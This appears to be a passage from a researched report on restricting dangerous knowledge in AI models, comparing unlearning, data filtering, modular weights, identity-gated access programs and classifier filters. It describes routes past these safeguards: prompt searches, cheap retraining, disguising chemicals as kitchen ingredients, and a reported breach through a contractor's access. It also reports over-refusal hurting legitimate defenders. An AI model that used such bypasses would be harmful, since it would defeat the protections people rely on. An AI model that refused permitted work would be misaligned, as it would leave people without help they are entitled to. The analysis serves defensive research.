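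GRAM also requires the developer to choose the restricted domains before pretraining. A developer who decides a year later to restrict chemistry separately can't easily move it out of the core. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that building GRAM into a commercial training system would take significant work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Adapters are much easier to introduce, and they give a stronger guarantee for a hospital's or an agency's own records.

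The switches need protection. If the server sets them after checking the user's login, a clever prompt can't turn on a module, because the model never decides whether the module is on. But a bug in the code that sets the switches could give every user the full model, and a thief who copied all the weights could switch on everything without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tests therefore apply only to attackers who don't have the missing module. A developer who publishes a model's weights can keep the restricted modules from attackers by deleting them first, but a developer who serves vetted virologists has to keep the virology module on its servers and guard it.

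## The case for removing dangerous knowledge from the general model

Few people who use a general AI model are virologists or security testers, so most would never notice if a developer left the most dangerous parts of those fields out of the public model. The developer could give a fuller model to people with a proven need. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates from data on how people use Anthropic's models that only 0.85 percent of requests concern pathogens.

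Supporters would rather remove dangerous knowledge than train the model to refuse to share it, because refusal leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a clever enough prompt might extract it. If the model doesn't have the knowledge, an attacker gains very little by getting past its refusals.

Removal alone doesn't create a need-to-know boundary, though. It applies to everyone who uses the model, so a vaccine researcher gets the same poor answer as an anonymous stranger. The boundary appears only when the developer also runs a second model that still has the knowledge and checks who may use it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed such an arrangement, in which everyday users get the reduced model and approved security professionals and virologists get the original. (They are a different team from Chain-of-Authorization's.)

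Of the two ways to remove knowledge, only data filtering can guarantee noninterference, and only if the filter catches all the dangerous text. Unlearning cannot guarantee it because it starts from weights that the dangerous text has already shaped.

### The WMDP test

Most researchers use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) to measure whether removal works. Li and colleagues built the benchmark for more than $200,000. It has roughly 4,000 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent.

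A public test containing dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or is one component of the dangerous knowledge. For example, one asks which virus can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which also matters for gene therapy. To check that these questions are a good substitute, Li and colleagues compared them with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

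*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, so a model can score well above the 25 percent expected from guessing without knowing any virology. A high score also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, which takes many correct steps in a row.

### Unlearning with RMU

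Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, came out of the same 2024 project and is still the method that newer ones have to beat. It scrambles the activations that dangerous text produces and tries to leave all others alone:

1. The developer collects a forget set, such as the biology papers behind WMDP's questions, and a retain set of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, to record what its activations used to be.
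3. The software picks a layer and a random direction in that layer's activations.
4. It runs both sets of text through the model and computes a loss with two parts.
5. It adjusts the weights in that layer and the two before it to reduce the loss, then repeats steps 4 and 5.

In the form that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives, the loss is

L = ‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + β ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖².

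Here h denotes the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ denotes those of the frozen copy. The texts x_F and x_R come from the forget and retain sets, u is the random direction, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first part pulls the activations for dangerous text toward the target. The second part penalizes any change in the activations for ordinary text, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

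Suppose the layer has only two activations, the target is (6, 8), and a virology passage produces (3, 1). The first part of the loss is 3² + 7² = 58, and the second part is zero because nothing has changed yet. Training then moves the virology passage's activations to (5, 7), which cuts the first part to 2. It also shifts one activation for an ordinary passage by 0.5. With β = 100, that shift adds 25, for a total of 27. A shift of 1 would have raised the total to 102, above the starting 58, so training has to make changes that mostly affect virology.

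Once training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal for every passage on the forbidden subject, so they can't compute an answer from it.

Li and colleagues' first version, CUT, used a more specific target. It compared the model's activations under a prompt describing it as a novice at, say, bioterrorism with those under a prompt describing it as an expert, and pushed the activations toward the novice ones. They tested CUT on two open models and measured general knowledge with MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects.

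| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but scores dropped more in the subjects closest to the forbidden material. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. The ordinary Wikipedia text used in training to preserve general knowledge did little to separate permitted virology from forbidden virology.

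An automated search for prompts got forbidden answers out of the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps. After CUT was applied, the search produced only gibberish in 2,500 steps over more than seven hours. The test used only one question per subject. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who can retrain the model can teach it the material again.

### Newer unlearning methods

Later work has tried to make unlearning harder to reverse and more precise. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes part of RMU's weakness to the fact that it mostly alters activations along the directions in which they vary most, where further training easily undoes the changes. The paper proposes a variant that concentrates on directions in which activations vary less.

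Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, concentrate on precision. Their method, PINT, doesn't send all forbidden text to the same place. It only requires that the activations just before a forbidden word reveal nothing about which word comes next. Training minimizes a measure of statistical dependence,

HSIC = (1/m²) · tr(KHLH),

over m positions in the text. The matrix K records how similar the activations are for each pair of positions, L has a 1 where two positions have the same next word and a 0 elsewhere, and H subtracts the averages. A second term, like RMU's, keeps activations for permitted text close to the original.

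Suppose a model knows the jobs of two doctors and two managers, and its activations for the four people lie at two points far apart. If both doctors are at one point and both managers are at the other, the job can be read from the activations, and HSIC is 0.25. HSIC is 0 if each point has one doctor and one manager. RMU would also bring HSIC to 0 by moving the activations for all four people to a single point, but the model could then no longer tell the people apart for any other purpose.

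In a test with 1,024 invented people, Shkabrii and colleagues tried to make models forget the jobs of 256 of them but remember what they had studied at university. The two methods, RMU and PINT, both brought accuracy on the jobs close to chance. RMU also reduced accuracy on the university subjects from 99 to 19 percent, while PINT kept it at 97 percent.

PINT also works on a much larger model than most unlearning studies use. On Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0 to 27.6 percent and MMLU by only 0.2 points. To look for leftover knowledge, Shkabrii and colleagues trained simple probes to read forgotten words from the model's activations. The probes found less after PINT than after any rival method, but probing is a weaker attack than retraining the model. Shkabrii and colleagues recommend combining unlearning with careful data selection and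 access control.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

A model can retain knowledge after unlearning even when its outputs show no sign of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

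By contrast, a network that started with random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs was then about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and here it passed on the English without the hidden Korean.

This led Lee and colleagues to a method they call UNDO, for "unlearn, noise, distill on outputs". The developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge with an existing method such as RMU. The next step damages a copy of the suppressed model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise:

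θ_new = (1 − α) θ + αβN.

Here θ is a weight in the suppressed model, N is the noise, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.83. Finally, the damaged copy learns to imitate the suppressed model until it regains at least 95 percent of that model's performance on permitted tasks.

The setting α controls how much the copy is damaged, from 0 (no change) to 1 (pure noise). More damage makes the knowledge harder to restore, but repairing the model then takes more computing. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much computing. It reduced labeling even more, needing labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

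Those results come from models of about 100 million parameters that were made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Google's Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters. It slowed relearning in every configuration, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it repaired the model too little, since distillation used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training. A large developer could use far more. Many developers already distill big models into cheaper ones, so they could remove dangerous subjects from a copy of the big model just before that step and keep the original for vetted users.

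### How a filter chooses what to discard

A filter usually relies on a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples to score how likely each document is to be dangerous. The developer sets a threshold and discards every document that scores above it.

Because dangerous documents are rare, even an accurate classifier can discard far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It discards 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91 percent of what it discards is harmless, and it still misses 50 dangerous documents. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document would catch some of those 50 but discard more harmless text.

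O'Brien and colleagues added a step before the classifier that needs less computation. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. This search cleared 91.58 percent of the documents for pretraining. The remaining 8.42 percent could either be discarded or go to a classifier that they had trained on about 198,000 examples.

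The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those for a final training stage with more scientific material. The weak filter was just as strict in pretraining, but for the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and so discarded only 4.96 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model.

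### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Because of the longest-answer trick, they also built two harder versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In the other, the model had to rate each answer without being shown the rest.

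When the filtered models rated each answer separately, they scored no better than chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that also scrambles activations on harmful text. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent loss outside biology.

The main advantage of filtering was resistance to further training. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, and the models still resisted relearning it better than models with any other defense. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not teach the filtered models the missing biology.

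This resistance can be cheap to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not many, and think that good training material may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

Filtered models can also use dangerous facts that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

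A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge when someone supplies it. This is a weakness if the developer publishes the weights, although an attacker who already has the right paper needs the model less. It is useful if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model search a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is serving trusted users. A vetted virologist could then use the same filtered weights as everyone else, but with access to the database. Retrieval's permission checks could protect dangerous expertise too, because the weights would not contain it.

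O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect by training the filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten with false information. They hoped to implant wrong beliefs, but the training often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject.

### From whole documents to single words

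Anthropic published a study, *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic used a classifier to find documents relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Maiwald and colleagues cite the study among the evidence that filtering weakens a model in the filtered subject but leaves its other abilities largely intact.

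Both studies discarded whole documents. If a long page about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella once, discarding the page loses useful text about farming, while keeping it leaves the salmonella passage in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. The software either replaces a forbidden token with a blank or lets the model read it without learning to predict it. The models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to test for dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

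An unfiltered model needed only one 7,000th of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens. It needed about one 30th to match a model trained with whole documents removed. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

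Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject wouldn't recognize the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and the one trained on text with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

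Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that work with biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, for example, learned from genomes, excluding those of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. As unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations. Filtered models gained 99 percent as much from growing on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral ones. However, retraining on the missing proteins restored the ability for less than $80, and most of those sequences are public.

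### Researchers who need the knowledge

One objection is that removal hurts the people who use dangerous knowledge to protect others. Li and colleagues concede that unlearning offensive cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, but they reply that defenders can apply for the full model. This works well for virology, where relatively few people need expert help and many of them already hold biosafety certificates. It works less well for cybersecurity, because any programmer may need to understand an attack to fix the flaw behind it. Wybitul adds that some countries lack suitable certificates, so some legitimate researchers would be left with the reduced model.

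A rival proposal keeps the knowledge in the model and controls when it appears. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when the server has put a special marker at the start of the reply, where users can't write. One model can then serve everyone, much as with SudoLM's secret key. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so this approach loses the main benefit of removing it.

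### Mislabeled documents

Filtering depends on accurate labels, and models can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A few virology papers missed by a filter might similarly teach a model more than their number suggests. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, filtering fared much worse than GRAM when half the labels were missing.

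Supporters reply that a developer can compensate for labeling errors by discarding more data. Rathi and Radford found that these errors make filtering less effective, but that even a poor classifier works well with a lower threshold and enough pretraining. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments at 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest and had 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins barely changed. This result may not carry over to text, because proteins come with reliable labels for the virus they belong to, and text about viruses overlaps with the rest of medicine much more than viral proteins overlap with other proteins.

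Filtering by token also makes imperfect labels more useful. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier, unlike a document classifier, could learn from weak labels and improve on them.

### Decisions made before training

Like GRAM, filtering requires a developer to decide what is too dangerous before training begins. That judgment can be difficult even for specialists. Li and colleagues wrote WMDP questions on chemistry but chose not to unlearn the subject, because they weren't sure that the added safety would justify the damage to general ability. If a developer filters out chemistry and later regrets it, teaching chemistry to the finished model may not fully restore what was lost. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that material added after pretraining may be less effective than the same material included from the start.

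Unlearning avoids this problem because the developer can go back to the original model. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes another method that avoids it. Like GRAM, the method produces both a full and a reduced model from one training run. So far it has removed only knowledge of Spanish and of Wikipedia's biology articles, and only from fairly small models.

The opposite mistake, leaving dangerous knowledge in the model, is harder to correct. If a developer discovers after training that a subject is dangerous, it can still use unlearning to remove the subject from a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

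## The case for one capable model behind identity checks and filters

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from the public model still has to decide who may use the version that keeps it. Supporters of the fifth view would put most of their effort into that decision and leave the knowledge in one capable model.

Wybitul argues for this with the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The user might be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system. A system that judges only the wording has to treat the two alike, so it will either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. Asking users why they want to know doesn't fix this, because an attacker can also claim to work on vaccines. The system needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as an ID check or a government certificate.

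A simple calculation shows how much identity can matter. Let p be the chance that the person asking means harm, H the harm an answer would then do, and B the benefit of answering anyone else. On average, answering does more good than harm if

pH < (1 − p)B.

Suppose answering a question for someone who means harm does 50,000 times as much harm as answering it for a legitimate user does good. The developer should then answer only if fewer than about 1 in 50,000 askers mean harm. If 1 in 10,000 anonymous askers mean harm, the developer should refuse all anonymous askers. If a certificate check lowers that rate to 1 in a million, the developer should answer everyone with a certificate. A filter that sees only the question can't make both decisions, because it can't tell who has a certificate.

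### Wybitul's framework

For the question about surface proteins, the proposed system would work in four steps:

1. Experts sort the field into content categories by risk. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is low risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate, and viral surface proteins are high.
2. The developer decides what proof each category requires. Basic biology needs none. An ID check is enough for the moderate category, and existing services charge less than $2 per user for one. The high-risk category needs a biosafety certificate.
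3. As the model writes its answer, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The software looks up the user's credentials. A certified virologist gets the answer, while anyone else gets a refusal that explains which proof would unlock it.

The system's response can also depend on the classifier's confidence. In borderline cases, the system might let the model finish, keep a more detailed log, and review the answer again before showing it.

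Unlike in Chain-of-Authorization, ordinary code compares the permissions, so the uncertainty lies only in the classifier and in the proof of identity.

Wybitul considers three ways to build the classifier. Separate models would be secure but too costly to maintain. In a model with removable modules, the module that switches on could show what an answer is about, though nobody has tested this for access control. Filters outside the model are the practical choice, since developers already use them.

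Verification inconveniences legitimate users very little if the developer requires it only for questions the model would otherwise refuse. They can accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are. It inconveniences them more if the developer also restricts questions that anyone can currently ask, which it might do to stop attackers from combining harmless-looking answers into a dangerous one.

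To put an upper limit on that burden, Wybitul imagines a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and estimates that it would affect 0.85 percent of requests. The estimate is based on 1 million anonymized conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "microb", "viral" or "infect", leaving out those with fragments such as "nutri" or "agric". A similar count for all of biology gave 2.98 percent.

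The method is rough. The search terms include "neuro" and "genet", so the total includes many conversations unrelated to pathogens. It also leaves out companies that connect to the model through their own software, and biotechnology firms may be more common among them. Most importantly, some users would be affected more than others, since a virologist would need permission for nearly every work question. But the virologist would have to verify only once, so the burden still seems small for biology.

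### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025, are among the best-documented filters of this kind. The "constitution" is a list of what the filters should allow and forbid. A language model uses the list to write many sample questions and answers, some of them disguised, and Anthropic trains the filters on these. When staff discover a new danger, they can change the list and retrain the filters without changing the main model.

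The first version had an input classifier that checked the user's request and an output classifier that checked the answer as the model generated it and could stop it at any point. An attacker had to get past both filters and get the main model to help. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, the filters reduced the attack success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computing.

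Filters that judge questions and answers separately can miss harmful exchanges. If an attacker asks the model to replace the names of chemicals with those of kitchen ingredients, the answer may look like a recipe to a filter that checks only the answer. The second version of Anthropic's filters, published in January 2026, therefore checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

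To save computing, the second version first runs a cheap check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the larger one costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f of exchanges, then the average cost is

c₁ + f c₂.

Suppose the small check uses 0.5 percent as much compute as writing the answer, the larger one uses 25 percent, and the larger one runs only on the 2 percent of exchanges that look suspicious. Together they add 1 percent to the compute, compared with 25 percent if the larger check ran on every exchange. Anthropic reported that its full system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run its large conversation-reading classifier on everything. The full system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique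 that gets answers to nearly all forbidden questions.

Wybitul points out that outside filters have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they guard, and an attacker can try to write something that the model can interpret but the filter can't. The second version's lightweight check should help because it reads the main model's activations.

Government testers have also attacked the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found vulnerabilities both before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the system. The filters make attacks harder, but the vulnerabilities found after release show that Anthropic's own testing had missed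 some.

These filters are better at blocking dangerous expertise than at protecting confidential facts. A classifier can learn to recognize a lesson on chemical weapons, but nothing about an informant's name marks it as secret. Bhatt and colleagues raised much the same objection to filters in offices.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first large trusted access program for cybersecurity relied on choosing the users. Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public and wanted new safeguards before deploying similar models widely.

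In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model. Anthropic admitted that it did not have safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

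The results are the best argument for keeping knowledge of attacks in the model. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. By October, reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total high or critical. A model that had never learned how attacks work would probably have found far fewer.

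Filters then allowed a wider release. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a way to make the model broadly available while blocking cyber work that could serve attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5 inside security products, where a customer might submit code and receive suggested patches but can't ask the model for anything else. This lowers the risk because an attacker can't steer the model through conversation. It also limits defenders, so some security teams still need direct access.

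### The Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most cyber work, and that the new program gives qualified professionals stronger capabilities and looser filters. It has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail:

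| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorized penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
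| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers offer the same models, including Mythos, and differ only in how strictly the filters treat cybersecurity. Joining the program changes both the filters and which models a user can choose. Some activities, such as extortion and large-scale data destruction, are prohibited in every tier.

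Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organizations supply their registration details. For the Red Team tier, a company's own testers must also provide evidence of their skills, such as professional certificates or published research, and confirmation that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. The company must attest that it runs background checks.

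The program resembles a need-to-know boundary in that permission for cybersecurity doesn't loosen the filters on research biology, so even a user in the highest tier has access to only one compartment. Anthropic advises companies to give the Specialized tier only to staff whose work the Red Team tier still blocks, and to give most employees no special access. Administrators on Enterprise plans can do this by assigning access to roles. But on the smaller Team plans, approval covers every user, so a security company's bookkeeper gets the same access as its malware analysts.

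Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. By default, people review exchanges that its automated systems flag. Some organizations are exempt from data storage. Approved users still run into mistaken refusals, which Anthropic says it is trying to reduce.

### OpenAI's program for cybersecurity

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's most capable cyber model at that point. By May there were three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and verified defenders could use it with less restrictive filters. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive.

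OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a publicly known software flaw. The standard version declined to write a program demonstrating the flaw and offered defensive help instead. With trusted access, the model wrote the program but wouldn't use it against a live server. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber used the program against a live test server and retrieved basic system information.

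The middle level changes the filters, while the top level also changes the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the main difference was that it refused fewer requests. Some refusals come from the model's own training, and loosening an outside filter doesn't remove them. OpenAI's top level therefore partly resembles giving each group its own weights, although the ordinary weights contain much the same knowledge.

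OpenAI also requires stronger account security for its most permissive models, limits them to approved uses, and monitors for misuse. In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from the leading models, so false refusals were affecting the people these programs are meant to help.

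OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level of its risk scale. OpenAI still released it broadly on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work.

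### Trusted access for biology

In biology, OpenAI offers vetted users a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI's *Rosalind* describes as purpose-built for life sciences research. It helps scientists interpret sequencing data, compare possible drug targets and plan experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* announced that the model was available to qualified customers through trusted access, along with a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

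At launch, only US business customers could apply for access to GPT-Rosalind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, they had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments. These conditions leave much of the daily supervision to the customer. US university labs can now apply through a separate route, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A paid subscription alone doesn't give anyone access.

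In May 2026 OpenAI extended access to selected US government agencies and allied partners working on public health and biodefense. It also started sponsoring access for developers of tools such as early warning systems for outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says qualified applicants anywhere in the world can apply to the sponsored program. One early partner is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat.

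Anthropic also restricts access to its AI's biology abilities. In August it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. But *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't offer such research abilities to general users of its most capable model. Owens also describes a proposal from the research organization RAND to create tiers of access to the most dangerous biological datasets. This would apply the same idea to the data used to build models, much of which is now free to download.

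### The US restrictions of June 2026

For a few weeks in June 2026, the US government partly decided who could use the newest models. Early that month, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Soon afterward, the administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone days after introducing them, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

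On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to the Associated Press (O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The same day, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI said this kind of approval process shouldn't become the long-term default. Fable 5 remained offline, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version of Mythos.

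That outcome makes some sense if users' identities matter more than the filters, since the government could vet a few infrastructure companies but not the public. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were making the choice company by company, without a law or oversight. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If Stamos is right, the restriction mostly kept the model from legitimate users.

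The broadest limits didn't last. In August Anthropic described Fable 5 as a broad release, and by October the public could use its successor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI released Astra widely in September. The government still helps decide who gets the least restricted versions by reviewing applicants for Anthropic's Specialized tier.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

In all these programs, a thief who logs in as a vetted user gets that user's permissions. The same is true of the fuller model in the fourth view, but fewer people can reach dangerous knowledge if most accounts connect to a model that lacks it. Here every account connects to a model that has the knowledge, and only the login and the filters keep unvetted people from it.

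The more accounts a program has, the more thefts it should expect. If thieves take over 1 in 1,000 accounts each year, a program with 200 organizations and 25 users in each should expect five thefts a year. But Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. At the same rate, a program with 200,000 accounts should expect 200 thefts a year. A program that serves most of the world's defenders would be too large for its staff to know every user.

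Developers are trying to reduce the theft of logins and access keys. Anthropic requires users in the two higher tiers to use logins that a fake website can't capture, and will extend this requirement to the Defense tier on December 15, 2026. Until then, Defense users can still connect their software with access keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average, which is enough time to do damage. The Specialized tier also requires managed devices with malware protection, because a thief who controls an employee's computer may not need to steal a login.

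At least one such program may already have failed. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that members of a Discord group reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. One post is weak evidence, but the story is plausible because contractors often have real credentials and less supervision than employees.

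Verification also does little against a vetted user who decides to misuse the model. Certificates and background checks show a person's training and past conduct, but not what they intend to do. The model can't easily tell whether a penetration tester has permission to attack a given server either. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorization.

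Logs let the developer connect a suspicious request to a real person and close the account. Wybitul expects ID checks for moderate-risk subjects to work mainly by supporting investigations and deterring misuse. This seems reasonable for crimes that take many steps or that an attacker wants to repeat. It is less reassuring for a pathogen, because an investigation might begin only after the harm was done, and some attackers might not care about being identified.

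### Unequal access

A developer that checks identity has to decide whose documents to trust. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organization might not qualify because of the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to other uses, or the risk that a government forces it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

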